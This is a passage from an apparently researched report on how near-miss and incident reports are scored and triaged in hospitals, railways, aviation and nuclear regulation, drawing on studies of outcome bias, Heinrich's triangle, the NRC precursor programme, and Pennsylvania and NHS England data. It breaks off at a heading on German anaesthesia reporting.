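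Severity can be just as uncertain, though, and a one-level difference in the rating can decide whether a review is compulsory. In the guide's MRI example, the worst case was somewhere between major and catastrophic, depending on what a flying oxygen cylinder would have hit. The scorer chose catastrophic, which gave the event a 3 and made a review compulsory. A major rating would have given it a 2 and no compulsory review, so one person's judgment decided whether a team spent weeks on the case.

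### Reading a lucky escape as a success

The person who imagines the worst case for a near miss already knows that it didn't happen. *Outcome bias* is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by what people knew when they made it. It can make a dangerous situation look safe because it ended well, as happened when space shuttles kept returning with damaged tiles.

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue that managers fail to learn from near misses because they regard them as successes and then feel safer. In their account, a near miss may lower the risk people feel without changing the risk they could calculate. In one experiment, all participants received data on failures, but only some also read a paragraph about near misses, so comparing the two groups shows how that paragraph affects decisions.

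In *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) found that people who had come through a near miss involving a flood or a possible hurricane took fewer precautions against the next one. According to a summary on the press-release site Newswise, this was true of professional risk experts as well as the general public, so training in risk may not be enough to protect a reviewer from the bias.

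The effect also depends on how people interpret a near miss. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied responses to hazards that included a hurricane and a storm approaching an oil rig. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated later dangers and made riskier choices, but other kinds of near miss can prompt people to act. The wording of a report might therefore affect how highly reviewers rank it. "Wrong bag returned to shelf, patient fine" sounds less serious than "nurse nearly connected concentrated potassium", although both describe the same event.

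These results may not apply directly to triage, because the participants were deciding how to respond to a hazard, whereas triage staff judge somebody else's event and may be more detached. *Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events* is closer to triage because it examines whether observers recognise near misses. Its hypothesis is that they do so more readily in organisations with a strong safety climate.

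If the bias does affect triage, the scoring tools won't remove it. Suppose the two airliners missed each other by pure luck, without either pilot seeing the other. Luck belongs to barrier 7, which has a weight of 1, so the correct score is X1, worth 100,000 points. A scorer who takes the safe landing as evidence that the crews were in control might instead credit people's awareness and assume that the three barriers after it were also intact. The total would then be 7 and the score X4, worth 100 points, which is a thousandth of the correct value.

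The same thing could happen to the report about the potassium bag. A scorer who is impressed that the nurse read the label might decide that the reasonable worst case is an extra night in hospital, which would usually score 1 instead of 3. A duty to report near misses gets the form to triage, but it can't prevent a scorer from rating it too low.

### How often staff get the grade wrong

*Quality review of an adverse incident reporting system and root cause analysis* (Khorsandi, Skouras and colleagues, 2012) checked the grades staff gave to incidents in the surgical department of Ninewells Hospital in Dundee, Scotland. Staff grade each incident from 1 to 5 when they report it. Grades 4 and 5 are "red" and get priority for a full review. Between May 2004 and December 2009, staff reported 3,142 incidents and graded 81 of them red, but 19 of the 81 (23%) did not meet the hospital's criteria.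 The researchers suggest that some reporters were biased or did not know the criteria.

The criteria cover cost, disruption and publicity as well as danger to patients, so an event could be red because it might attract bad national press. Staff shortages accounted for 24 of the 81 red reports. An event with no obvious injury gets a 1 for physical harm, so a nurse who followed the table literally would have put the potassium bag at the bottom.

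A red grade did not guarantee a review either. The hospital analysed the causes of 47 of the 81 incidents and put recommendations into practice after only 12. A designated reviewer used their judgement to choose which incidents to analyse, but 31 of the reports lacked vital information.

A serious event wrongly graded green may never get a review, while an event wrongly graded red only wastes some of the reviewers' time. Khorsandi and colleagues checked only the red reports, so they could not count the serious events that were graded lower. If just 2% of the other 3,061 reports were serious, staff had missed about 61 serious events, almost as many as the 62 they graded correctly. A hospital could estimate this error by regrading a random sample of its low-graded reports. At a rate of 2%, a sample of 300 would contain about six serious events. Having two trained reviewers grade the same reports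 separately would also help, because the Dundee study compared reporters' grades with the written criteria and could not show how often two such reviewers would disagree.

### Can software do the sorting?

Software could read every report without taking reviewers' time away from full reviews. In *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025) built a system for the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures. Human editors have to work out whether each new report concerns an incident already in the database. The system converts the text of the report and of every known incident into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then ranks the incidents by their similarity to the report.

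The researchers used 3,805 reports about 815 incidents and set aside 475 entries for the final test. Models that compare meaning did better than older methods that match words. Using the full description as well as the title improved the ranking measures by 15 to 25 percentage points, and more training data also improved results.

A tool like this could keep reviewers from treating five accounts of one event as five events. But it does not grade severity, and the researchers tested it only on past reports. Each of those reports already belonged to a known incident, and they left out entries about harms that had not yet occurred. The results therefore don't show whether the tool would detect a new kind of danger, which is where a human reviewer most needs help.

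Software that did grade severity would need to be tested on serious events specifically, because overall accuracy can be misleading. If the 62 confirmed red incidents in Dundee were the only serious ones, a program that never graded anything red would have been right 98% of the time and would have missed all 62. It would be better to measure *sensitivity*, the share of serious events the program flags, and the number of false alarms.

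Sensitivity is hard to measure when serious events are rare. If 2% of a test set of 475 reports were serious, it would contain only nine or ten serious events. Even a program that caught all ten might have a true sensitivity as low as 74%, at the 95% confidence level. To show with the same confidence that its sensitivity is at least 95%, it would have to catch 59 serious events without a miss. The Dundee surgeons took more than five years to collect about that many, so most hospitals would have to pool their reports to test such a program properly. Once the program was in use, hospitals would also need people to read a random sample of the reports it marked as routine, to find out what it was missing.

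## Do near misses reveal causes that harm events do not?

A hospital team may spend 40 hours reviewing the potassium bag near miss, even if the hospital has scored it correctly. The review is worthwhile only if whatever led the nurse to pick up the wrong bag could also lead another nurse to connect one. This assumption is an instance of the *common-cause hypothesis*, which holds that near misses and accidents have the same causes, so studying near misses and fixing the problems found can prevent accidents.

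If near misses and harm events have exactly the same causes, as the common-cause hypothesis holds, near misses reveal no causes that harm events wouldn't eventually reveal too. They are still useful because they happen more often and hurt nobody. Having more events to study matters a great deal to an industry that hardly ever has an accident, but much less to a hospital that already has more harm events than it can review. If the hypothesis is wrong, near misses may reveal plenty of new causes, but fixing them won't prevent harm events.

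### Heinrich's triangle

The hypothesis goes back to H. W. Heinrich, who worked mainly in insurance and published *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931. He estimated that of 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and 1 causes a major injury. Safety staff often draw these numbers as a triangle, with the major injury at the top. Heinrich wanted employers to act on accidents of every severity instead of waiting for major injuries.

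*The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents* (Wright, 2002), a doctoral thesis on the hypothesis, recounts that later researchers found very different ratios. Bird analysed about 1.75 million accident reports from 297 companies and found 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 incidents without visible damage for every serious injury. Skiba, using West German records, estimated 70,000 near accidents for every death. The three ratios don't quite measure the same thing, since Heinrich's covered accidents of the same kind involving the same person, while Bird combined many kinds of accident.

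Heinrich also classified 50,000 accidents by cause and reported that major injuries, minor injuries and accidents without injury had nearly the same pattern of causes. But he gave each accident only one cause, seems to have chosen all the causes himself, and didn't test whether anyone else would have chosen the same ones. Later editions of his book omitted this analysis without explanation. The 1980 edition, with Petersen and Roos as co-authors, rejected the idea that severe injuries have the same causes as frequent minor ones.

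### Shared causes without a fixed ratio

Wright argues that it is a mistake, though a common one, to treat the ratio as evidence for shared causes or its failure as evidence against them.

Suppose distracted train drivers sometimes pass red signals. At a busy junction, 1 in 50 of these errors might end in a collision, while none would on a branch line with no other trains. The ratio of near misses to collisions would differ between the two places, even though distraction causes all of the errors.

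The ratio can also hold when the causes differ. If a chemical plant has 300 falls on its stairs for every explosion, year after year, the ratio is stable, but better handrails won't prevent the next explosion. Wright cites unpublished work by the safety researcher Andrew Hale, who found that almost all injuries that kept workers off work at a Dutch chemical plant happened during activities such as walking around the site and using the stairs. Tinline and a co-author found little or no correlation between such injuries and leaks of hazardous material.

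The 1980 edition of Heinrich's book relied on injury figures by type of accident. Handling materials accounted for 25% of temporary disabling injuries but only 6% of deaths and permanent total disabilities. Electricity accounted for 13% of deaths and permanent total disabilities but a negligible share of the lesser injuries. Wright objects that the book confuses the frequency of accidents at each severity with their causes. The figures also give only the type of accident, and the same poor training could cause both a strained back and an electrocution.

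She is right that these figures don't refute the hypothesis, but they do show a practical danger. A reviewer who chose what to study by the number of minor injuries would study a great deal of lifting and almost no electrical work, even if the two shared some causes.

### The British railway test

A proper test has to compare the causes of near misses with those of harm events. Wright and van der Schaaf (2005) did this for near misses and accidents at one British railway company in *Near Miss Versus Accident Causation in the UK Rail Industry*, and Wright's thesis describes a comparison of this kind in detail.

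The thesis covers 240 incidents, most of them involving train drivers. Of these, 17 killed or injured someone, 25 caused damage and 198 were near misses. Wright used a single list of 21 possible causes for all 240 and assigned 750 causes in total. To check the coding, two experienced people independently classified 14 of the incidents. They agreed on 29 causes and disagreed on 8, an agreement rate of 78%.

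The company had investigated serious incidents in more depth, and Wright assigned an average of 4.6 causes to each incident with a death or injury and 2.9 to each near miss. She therefore compared proportions instead of totals. If fatigue made up the same share of causes at every level of severity, that would fit the hypothesis even if serious incidents had more causes each.

The list sorts 21 causes into four broad groups: technical causes, errors by front-line staff, local matters such as training and maintenance, and company-wide matters such as procedures and design. Only the three causes in the table differed significantly between levels of severity, and none of the groups did.

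| Cause | Share of causes in incidents with death or injury | Share of causes in near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-based errors (mistakes in working out an unfamiliar problem) | 10.2% | 2.3% |
| Training | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| Procedures | 16.6% | 6.9% |

Wright describes this as qualified support for the hypothesis. She suspects that the investigation methods explain some of the differences. Managers investigated the accidents, and they may be quick to blame training and procedures. The near misses came from drivers' confidential reports and interviews, and drivers may not recognise their own knowledge-based errors.

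This explanation is plausible, but the support for it is probably weaker than the count of 3 out of 21 suggests. Technical causes made up about 5% of causes in incidents with a death or injury and 14% in near misses, yet this difference did not count as significant. Wright had tightened the threshold for significance because she was making many comparisons and some would look significant by chance. That is sensible when a researcher hopes to find differences, but this hypothesis predicts none, so a stricter threshold makes the hypothesis easier to support. At the usual 5% threshold, two of the four broad groups would have differed significantly. With only 17 serious incidents, the test could also easily miss a real difference.

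The near misses involved some causes that the injuries and deaths did not. Maintenance and staffing contributed to near misses and to damage, but to none of the 17 most serious incidents. This could mean that near misses reveal these causes before they injure anyone, or that the causes rarely lead to injury. The difference could also be due to chance, because Wright assigned only 78 causes to the 17 incidents. A cause that makes up 1% of all causes would be missing from a random set of 78 almost half the time.

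### Evidence from other fields

Some other tests support the hypothesis. *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents* (Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf, 2007) used Dutch data on trains that had passed signals at danger and found the same patterns of causes in accidents and near misses.

In a 1998 study that Wright discusses, Kaplan, Battles and Mercer compared the causes of 371 events in blood transfusion, grouping near misses by potential severity and actual events by the harm they did. Near misses that could have been fatal had similar causes to events that were fatal or serious, and near misses that could have caused minor injuries had similar causes to events that did. The causes differed significantly only among events with no actual or potential ill effects. But the researchers compared only broad categories of cause and used a very strict significance threshold of 0.001, so they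 could have missed differences among the serious events as well.

Salminen and colleagues found evidence against the hypothesis when they studied 99 serious workplace accidents in southern Finland in 1992. The 20 fatal accidents had a significantly different mix of contributing factors from the other 79. Organisational factors made up 11% of the contributing factors in the fatal accidents and 7% in the others, while work habits made up 11% and 17% respectively. Wright criticises the study for not testing which individual factors differed, and for counting some accidents as "serious" that only had the potential to be serious. The sample of 20 fatal accidents is also small. Still, the study suggests that fatal accidents may have partly different precursors from less serious ones.

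Some kinds of accident may also produce few visible near misses. In a 1991 study, Brown watched traffic for three days and recorded 665 conflicts, or near collisions. Records for the same place listed 378 crashes over the previous five years, and 142 of them involved left turns, but Brown saw very few left-turn conflicts. Three days may not have been representative, and Wright correctly notes that Brown compared types of event instead of causes. But anyone who set priorities from the conflicts alone would have overlooked more than a third of the crashes.

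Hale suggests a narrower version of the hypothesis that fits much of this evidence. In his view, each type of accident has its own triangle, and only near misses that could have developed into that accident are likely to share its causes. Falls on the stairs and chemical leaks belong to different triangles, so studying falls won't explain leaks.

This version requires someone to judge which near misses could have become serious, and Wright's experience with the railway's confidential reporting system shows that this is hard. When drivers rated the potential consequences of their own reports, they rated a third as potentially fatal. A rating scale for the system's administrators also proved unreliable.

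*Applying AcciMap to test the common cause hypothesis using aviation near misses* (Thoroman, Salmon and Goode, 2020) defines a more demanding version of the hypothesis, in which similar *networks* of factors contribute to near misses and accidents. Fatigue and poor training might contribute to both, for example, but combine differently in each. Two lists of causes could then match closely even though the events developed differently.

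### Does learning from near misses reduce accidents?

Direct evidence that near-miss programmes prevent accidents would let organisations skip the question of causes. Woodier looked for such evidence in 125 articles on healthcare and 108 on other safety-critical industries, published between 2000 and 2022, and interviewed 52 people. He found no evidence that learning from near misses had improved patient safety, and only limited evidence from the other industries.

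Woodier found that people in all the industries he examined often assume the benefit of near-miss reporting or extrapolate it from the common-cause hypothesis. Researchers have not validated this hypothesis for the different types of near miss in healthcare, and Woodier doubts that it suits complex modern systems, where incidents can emerge from many factors without apparent warning. He does think near misses have been useful to other industries as one source of information within a wider safety management system.

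The effects of near-miss programmes are very hard to measure, so the lack of evidence doesn't show that they fail. Companies usually make several safety changes at once, as Wright points out, and nobody knows how long each one takes to work. Serious accidents are also rare. If a near-miss programme cut a company's serious accidents from two a year to one, a researcher would need more than 20 years of data from before the change, and as many from after it, to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual significance level.

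Hospitals can more easily measure whether they act on the reports. As'ad proposes a "learning yield", the share of near misses that lead to a corrective action within 90 days, but cautions that a high yield does not prove that harm has fallen. A hospital could take corrective action on every near miss within 90 days and still injure as many patients as before.

### How the US nuclear regulator calculates a near miss

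The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) connects near misses with accidents more directly. Its Accident Sequence Precursor programme calculates how likely each event was to end in core damage, the severe damage to a reactor's fuel that can follow a loss of cooling. The programme began in the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

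NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes how the program screens and analyzes event reports from nuclear plants. Plants have to report certain events, and a contractor checks the reports against a list of criteria, such as a loss of outside power or the failure of an emergency cooling system. About 85% of reports go no further. For the rest, analysts may use a risk model of the plant, which contains sequences of failures that could lead to core damage. They match the failures that happened to these sequences and calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed.

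If the event could have started an accident, the result is a *conditional core damage probability*. Suppose a plant loses outside power. For this to damage the core, the emergency generators must fail, with a chance of 1 in 1,000, and staff must fail to restore power in time, with a chance of 1 in 100. (These numbers are invented.) The probability of core damage is then

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1 in 100,000

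If one generator was already broken that day, the chance that the others would fail might rise to 1 in 50. The probability of core damage would then be 1 in 5,000, or 20 times as high, even though the power cut was the same. A real model adds up the probabilities of many such sequences.

Often nothing starts an accident, but staff discover that a safety system would not have worked if they had needed it. The analysts then calculate how much this raised the probability of core damage while the system was out of order. Roughly,

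increase in probability = added risk per year × fraction of a year out of order

If a broken pump adds a risk of 2 in 100,000 a year, leaving it broken for 92 days adds about 5 in a million, while a four-hour fault adds about 9 in a billion. Real cases show the same contrast. According to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), a 92-day outage of a high-pressure cooling system at the Browns Ferry plant counted as a precursor, but an outage of about four hours in the same type of system at the Hatch plant did not.

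The threshold for a precursor is a probability of 1 in a million. For events that could start an accident, the threshold may be higher, because the event must also be at least as dangerous as a standard loss of cooling at that plant. A transformer fire at the Waterford plant, for example, had a probability of 6 in a million but was not a precursor, because the threshold there was 18 in a million. An event with a probability of at least 1 in 1,000 is a "significant" precursor, which the NRC reports to Congress.

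Few events reach even the lower threshold. Plants filed 165 reports in 2024. The contractor screened out 141, and analysts examined the other 24 and found 9 precursors. NRC counted a tenth precursor, a generator failure for which the plant had filed no event report. *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, gives a much lower rate for 1969 to 2005, with 262 precursors among 63,005 events, or 0.42%. That averages about 71 per ten years, fewer than the 74 from 2015 to 2024 that NRC calls the lowest ten-year total on record, so the two counts probably follow different rules.

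The precursors also vary widely in risk. Two of the 74 accounted for about 65% of the total risk, so each carried, on average, about 67 times the average for the other 72. A reviewer who divided time equally among the 74 would spend less than 3% of it on those two.

Scarce expertise is one reason to select so strictly. When the commission moved the programme to NRC's research office in 1998, it told the office not to use scarce resources on incidents that were not significant to risk.

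### Why other sectors can't easily copy the method

To use the nuclear method, a sector needs to agree on which accident it is trying to prevent, know the main sequences that lead to it, and have reasonable estimates of how often each safeguard fails. It also needs reports detailed enough to show which safeguards were still working. The NRC has all of these and applies them to one main type of accident and fewer than 200 reports a year.

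A hospital would struggle to do the same for the potassium bag. It would need to know how often nurses on that ward fail to read a label, how often a second check catches the mistake and how often someone stops the drip in time. It would also need similar estimates for the many other ways treatment can go wrong. Most of these safeguards depend on people, whose reliability changes with workload and experience. The European aviation scheme avoids part of this problem by giving each barrier a fixed weight, but those weights are not measured failure rates.

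British railways fall in between. Engineering X's *A systems approach to reducing train accident risk* describes nine main groups of events that can lead to a train accident, including trains passing signals at danger, broken rails and objects on the line. A list like this helps reviewers recognise a precursor, even if they can't calculate its probability.

The nuclear method also has a weakness, because its models may omit the sequence that causes the next accident. The NRC therefore lets reviewers select any event that, in their experience, could have led to core damage, and it uses what analysts learn to improve the models. For example, a near miss may show, before any accident does, that two systems can fail together or that operators have a way to recover that the model left out.

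How much near misses reveal depends on how well people already understand the technology. In its review of the decade to 2024, the NRC reported no new ways for components to fail. A newer industry might learn more from its near misses, but without a good model of how its accidents happen, it would find it harder to tell which near misses deserve a review.

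## What happened in hospital systems that made near misses reportable?

US nuclear plants filed 165 event reports in 2024. Hospitals in Pennsylvania file that many about every five hours, because state law requires them to report events that harmed nobody. England's National Health Service (NHS) receives about ten times as many reports as Pennsylvania, most of them voluntary. These two hospital systems are therefore good places to check whether harmless events crowd out serious ones.

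### Pennsylvania's compulsory reports

Pennsylvania passed its law in 2002, and compulsory reporting began on 28 June 2004, according to *Reporting Requirements* by the Patient Safety Authority, the state agency that analyses the reports. In its annual report for 2025, the Patient Safety Authority (2026) describes Pennsylvania as the only US state that requires hospitals to report safety events, however minor.

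The law distinguishes two kinds of event. A *serious event* kills a patient or causes an unexpected injury that needs extra care. An *incident* could have injured the patient but did not cause an unexpected injury or require extra care. The nurse who puts the potassium bag back has an incident to report, and so does a nurse who connects the bag for a few seconds without any effect. Incidents therefore include both near misses and events that reached the patient but did little or no harm.

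*Patient Safety in Acute and Ambulatory Care in 2025* (Kepner and Jones, 2026) counted 326,672 reports in 2025, 3.6% more than the year before. Incidents made up 96.0% and serious events 4.0%, or about 13,000. Anyone reading the reports in order of arrival would read, on average, 24 incidents for every serious event.

The state health department, which regulates hospitals, avoids this because hospitals sort the reports before sending them. The Authority, which studies events and gives advice, receives both serious events and incidents. The department receives the serious events but not the incidents, so additional near-miss reports don't lengthen its queue.

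This works only if hospitals classify events correctly, because a serious event filed as an incident never reaches the regulator. The Authority and the health department found inconsistencies in their data, and since 2015 hospitals have had 28 guiding principles for telling the categories apart.

The Authority could not read every report closely. Reading the 2025 reports at 10 minutes each would take about 54,000 hours, or a year's work for 30 people. The Authority lists 36 employees, including editors, IT staff and a lawyer. Three are research scientists, who review reports and write articles about them. Eight patient safety advisors work with hospitals and surgical centres around the state.

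The Authority mostly looks for patterns. In 2025 its researchers published six journal articles with partners. Three were yearly tallies, and the others covered drugs that staff confuse with each other, falls among patients about to go home, and 336 events involving language barriers. Twelve shorter newsletter pieces each covered a single danger, such as fivefold dosing errors with concentrated insulin or tourniquets that staff forget to remove after drawing blood. Advisors made 387 visits during a year-long project on infections in surgical centres. The Authority spent about $7.8 million in 2025, or roughly $24 per report, although some of the money paid for work on infections in nursing homes.

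This kind of work suits near misses. In a study of which drugs people mix up, a potassium bag that went back on the shelf is as informative as one that reached a patient. The number of reports in each category, however, would be a poor guide to what to study first. Errors in procedures, treatments and tests were the most common type of event, at 32.1% of reports, but complications of procedures, treatments and tests accounted for 55.4% of the serious events.

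Pennsylvania's officials do not seem to treat a rise in reports as a sign of more danger. In 2024, reports rose by 9.5%, serious events by 7.3% and the most harmful events by 1.1%, according to the Betsy Lehman Center's *Pennsylvania’s patient safety database tops 300,000 reports, a first in 2024*. The Authority's director called the increase in reporting "gratifying" and linked it to a good safety culture. In 2025, the most harmful events fell by 5.8% while total reports kept rising. Kepner and Jones warn that year-to-year changes may reflect how people report, so this fall is not good evidence that the programme works.

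Nobody in Pennsylvania appears to have measured crowding out. The Authority's annual report has no figures for how many reports its staff read one by one or how long serious events wait, and the most important full reviews take place inside the hospitals anyway. Health workers can anonymously submit a form if they think their hospital is not reporting a serious event or responding to it properly. The Authority received seven valid forms in 2025, against about 13,000 serious events. This is indirect evidence against widespread neglect, but many workers may not know about the form or may not dare to use it.

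### England's national archive

Since 2004, NHS staff have been encouraged to report any situation in which they think a patient's safety was at risk. Reporting near misses has stayed voluntary, but reporting deaths became compulsory in June 2010. Donaldson, Panesar and Darzi (2014), in *Patient-Safety-Related Hospital Deaths in England*, give figures for the quarter in which that rule began and the same quarter two years later. Total reports rose 17%, from 278,279 to 325,714, and reports of deaths rose about 30%, from 698 to 912.

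The growing number of reports about harmless incidents clearly did not stop staff from reporting deaths, although the new reporting duty could have hidden a smaller effect. These counts can't show whether anyone reviewed the deaths sooner or later than before.

Donaldson and his colleagues then studied 2,010 reports of adult deaths in acute hospitals. Two of them independently read every report. In 35% of cases, the main problem was that staff had mismanaged a patient whose condition was getting worse. The researchers could not classify 12%, often because the report was too vague. They also remarked that public debates about hospital deaths had barely mentioned these reports. A lack of time to read the reports probably doesn't explain this, since two people were able to read them all.

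England has since replaced its old national database, the National Reporting and Learning System, with Learn from Patient Safety Events. The new database received reports of 804,069 incidents between January and March 2026, according to the *Patient Safety Event Data Quarterly Publication* (2026) from NHS England, which runs the health service. Of the incidents with a harm grade, 64% caused no physical harm and 30.2% caused low harm.

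National staff read only a small share of incident reports. NHS England's *Reviewing patient safety events and developing advice and guidance*, written while the old database was still running, puts the number at about 32,000 a year. NHS England was then receiving roughly 2.5 million reports a year, so its clinicians read about 1.3% of them. They choose mainly by how much harm actually occurred, starting with deaths and severe harm. They also read coroners' letters about preventable deaths and every report from a patient or member of the public, whether or not anyone was hurt.

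The clinicians consider near misses at a later stage. If an incident suggests a new or neglected danger, they search the database for similar events, including ones that harmed nobody. These searches add several thousand lower-harm records a year to their reading. Because near misses are stored for searching rather than queued for review, a million more of them would barely delay the reading of a death report.

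The arrangement has the usual weakness of ranking by actual severity. A report about the potassium bag would probably stay unread in the archive until a similar mistake injured a patient. It would then help show how common the mistake was.

NHS England cites an official estimate that this review work saves 160 lives and £13.5 million in treatment costs a year. The estimate covers alerts and advice resulting from all the records, so the contribution of near misses is unknown.

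### When more reports look serious

The switch to the new database changed the harm grades that decide which records are reviewed first. NHS England's *NRLS to LFPSE Transition Report (January 2021 to December 2024)* (2026) compares the average month in the old system, up to September 2023, with the average month in the new one from July 2024.

| Physical harm | Old system, incidents a month | New system, incidents a month | Change |
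|---|---|---|---|
| None | 144,163 | 149,026 | +3.4% |
| Low | 52,780 | 68,544 | +29.9% |
| Moderate | 6,160 | 11,660 | +89.3% |
| Severe | 642 | 1,199 | +86.9% |
| Fatal | 558 | 1,273 | +128.0% |

NHS England thinks care is unlikely to have become this much more dangerous. Under the old system, hospitals checked the grades before uploading reports in batches, while the new system receives records immediately. Staff may also be unfamiliar with the new form or giving less priority to recording minor events.

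Reports of the most severe incidents have grown much faster than reports of the least severe. The old system received about 14,400 reports of severe or fatal incidents a year, and the new one about 29,700. At the rate seen in early 2026, the annual total would be about 31,000. If national clinicians can still read only about 32,000 records a year, these reports alone would now take up nearly all of their time, leaving little for patients' reports, coroners' letters or searches of the archive.

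That would be crowding out, but caused by reports with exaggerated harm grades rather than by near misses, much as false alarms used up the fictional regulator's spare reviews. It is also only an inference, because the 32,000 figure is old and NHS England may have more reviewers or better software by now.

NHS England's statistics measure only one delay, the time between an event and its entry in the national database. The median was 20 days in the year to March 2022 and is now zero. The statistics don't measure how long a record then waits for a clinician.

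### Letting hospitals choose what to investigate

Most reviews of individual events in England take place in NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals, ambulances and other services. Until recently, an event that met the threshold for a "Serious Incident" required an investigation. The 2022 *Patient Safety Incident Response Framework* abolished that category, and trusts now decide what to investigate and how. They began switching to the framework in autumn 2023, and each must publish an incident response plan, as the charity Patient Safety Learning explains.

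In principle, this directly corrects misplaced priorities. A trust that already understands why patients fall can skip investigating its next serious fall and use the time on the potassium bag. It can also choose a lighter response, such as an *after action review*, in which the people involved discuss what they expected to happen, what happened and why.

The Department of Health and Social Care's *Review of patient safety across the health and care landscape* (2025) includes unpublished estimates of how often trusts use each response. The table shows these alongside the annual number of incidents, projected from the early 2026 rate.

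| In a year | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Incidents in the national database | 3.2 million |
| Incidents graded severe or fatal | 31,000 |
| After action reviews and other lighter responses | 15,000 |
| Full investigations by trusts | Up to 3,000 |

Even if trusts investigated only severe or fatal incidents, at most about one in ten would get its own investigation. The real gap is probably smaller, because some of those incidents are graded wrongly and one investigation may cover several of them. A trust may also have good reasons to prefer a lighter response. Full investigations are scarce, but these figures are not evidence that near misses are the cause.

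Near misses might still take up a lot of time locally, because somebody at the trust has to look at each one and close it. If this takes 10 minutes, the average trust would spend about 1,400 hours a year on incidents that caused no harm. That would be enough time for 36 full reviews, at the 40 hours of team meetings assumed earlier for a hospital review. The average trust carries out about 15 investigations a year.

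This is the strongest argument from the English figures that crowding out occurs, but it depends on a guess about handling time. It also assumes that the people who close routine reports could investigate incidents instead. A ward manager who spends 10 minutes on a form between other tasks can't simply join an investigation team.

Acute trusts record anywhere from 9 to 124 incidents per 1,000 bed days, so researchers could test whether near misses crowd out serious reviews. If they do, the trusts that record the most incidents should take longer over serious reviews, or complete fewer, than trusts that record less but have similar patients and as many investigators. Changes within each trust over time would be better evidence, because a trust that records a lot may also be unusually good at investigating.

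### What the evaluations found

The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which carries out national safety investigations, looked at how trusts were coping with the new freedom, using feedback from hundreds of people on its courses and the trust investigation reports it regularly reads. Its *Investigating under the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF)*, published in October 2025, describes staff who liked the approach but often lacked the time or skill to use it.

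Investigators said they relied on written statements, rather than the interviews and discussions the framework recommends, mainly because of time pressure. Some trusts had set up teams of dedicated investigators, while in others staff went to training in their own time. Many incidents that would once have led to an investigation now get an after action review. HSSIB also found interest in analysing incidents by theme, the obvious way to handle large numbers of near misses, but trusts had trouble doing it.

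These findings resemble one part of crowding out, in which serious events get a less thorough review. But HSSIB traces the problem to money, training and support from senior managers, and it did not compare trusts that have many near misses with trusts that have few. The switch to after action reviews is also hard to judge, because it may mean that trusts review serious events too lightly, or that they no longer write a long report when a good conversation is enough.

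NHS England replied on 28 October 2025 that it was already updating its standards and training. It was also reviewing the investigation tools with HSSIB and had commissioned work to help regional health boards oversee the framework. None of these measures would reduce the number of reports.

The health department's review found another bottleneck after investigations end. Inquiries into maternity care had produced more than 450 recommendations in five years, and most recommendations to the NHS came without any estimate of their cost or likely effect. According to the review, these recommendations confuse staff and move clinicians into jobs checking that other clinicians comply. Bierbaum, Yu and Molloy (2025) also report, from interviews in Australia, that incident reviews often ended in weaker recommendations that needed fewer resources. More reviews of serious events would do little good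 in a hospital that can't act on the reviews it already has.

Serious events can also go without a proper review for reasons unrelated to the number of reports, which a ban on near-miss reports would not fix. In September 2026 a public inquiry reported on the harm to babies at the Countess of Chester Hospital in 2015 and 2016. Mondaq's *The Thirlwall Report*, a summary for health service leaders, recounts that the hospital's patient safety department did not put the rise in deaths on its risk register until about a year after the problem became apparent. The board did not routinely hear about newborn deaths. The inquiry criticised managers for protecting the hospital's reputation and for being unwilling to consider that a colleague might be harming patients.

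The government's Health Bill, under way in late 2026, would abolish NHS England and move most of its functions to the health department and regional boards, according to the law firm Weightmans' *Health Bill 2026* (2026), so the national reviewers might get a new employer. The government had also planned to hand HSSIB's work to the Care Quality Commission, which regulates health services, but dropped the plan in October, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions* (2026).

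The new framework is also spreading to general practices, and Health Innovation Network's *Piloting the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF) in General Practice (GP)* (2026) evaluates the second year of a pilot. Unlike hospitals, general practices probably record too few incidents for near misses to overwhelm reviewers soon. Only 573 of England's 6,235 practices recorded any incident in the first quarter of 2026, and together they recorded 1,554, fewer than the average hospital trust records in two months.

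### The case against collecting everything

Some researchers think hospitals took the wrong lesson from aviation. The criticism that hospitals collect too many reports and analyse too few is associated with Carl Macrae, Kaveh Shojania, Robert Wachter, and Pham and colleagues, among others. Neuhaus, Holzschuh and colleagues (2020) summarise the critics' case in *Erkenntnisse aus 10 Jahren CIRS‑AINS* ("Findings from ten years of CIRS-AINS"), then test part of it on a German system.

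According to the critics, hospitals copied the reporting form from other industries but not the staff and money behind it. In those industries, an investigator talks to the person who reported, finds out what happened and quickly proposes a change. They ask for reports that reveal something serious, specific or surprising, and try to keep the numbers low enough to deal with each one thoroughly. Hospitals, by contrast, invite reports about anything that might bear on safety and treat a high count as a success.

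The last point describes official attitudes in Pennsylvania and England fairly well. Pennsylvania's director was pleased to see reports increase, and NHS England says it wants "continual increases in recording". A hospital can meet a target for reports without learning anything from them, though there are good reasons to welcome more reports from staff who used to keep quiet.

The critics argue that if a hospital can't analyse its harm events promptly, it makes little sense to request even more reports of near misses and then not respond to them. Neuhaus and colleagues also give the case for reporting near misses. They are more common than harm events and easier to report, and hindsight is less likely to mislead the reviewer because there was no injury to explain.

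The critics make a strong case that hospitals analyse too little, but a weaker one that fewer reports would help. National reviewers in England already leave most reports of harmless incidents unread, so removing those reports would save them very little time. A hospital whose managers examine every form would save more, but this would help only if the managers spent that time reviewing serious events. A hospital short of money might cut a manager's post instead.

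### Six reports a year in German anaesthesia

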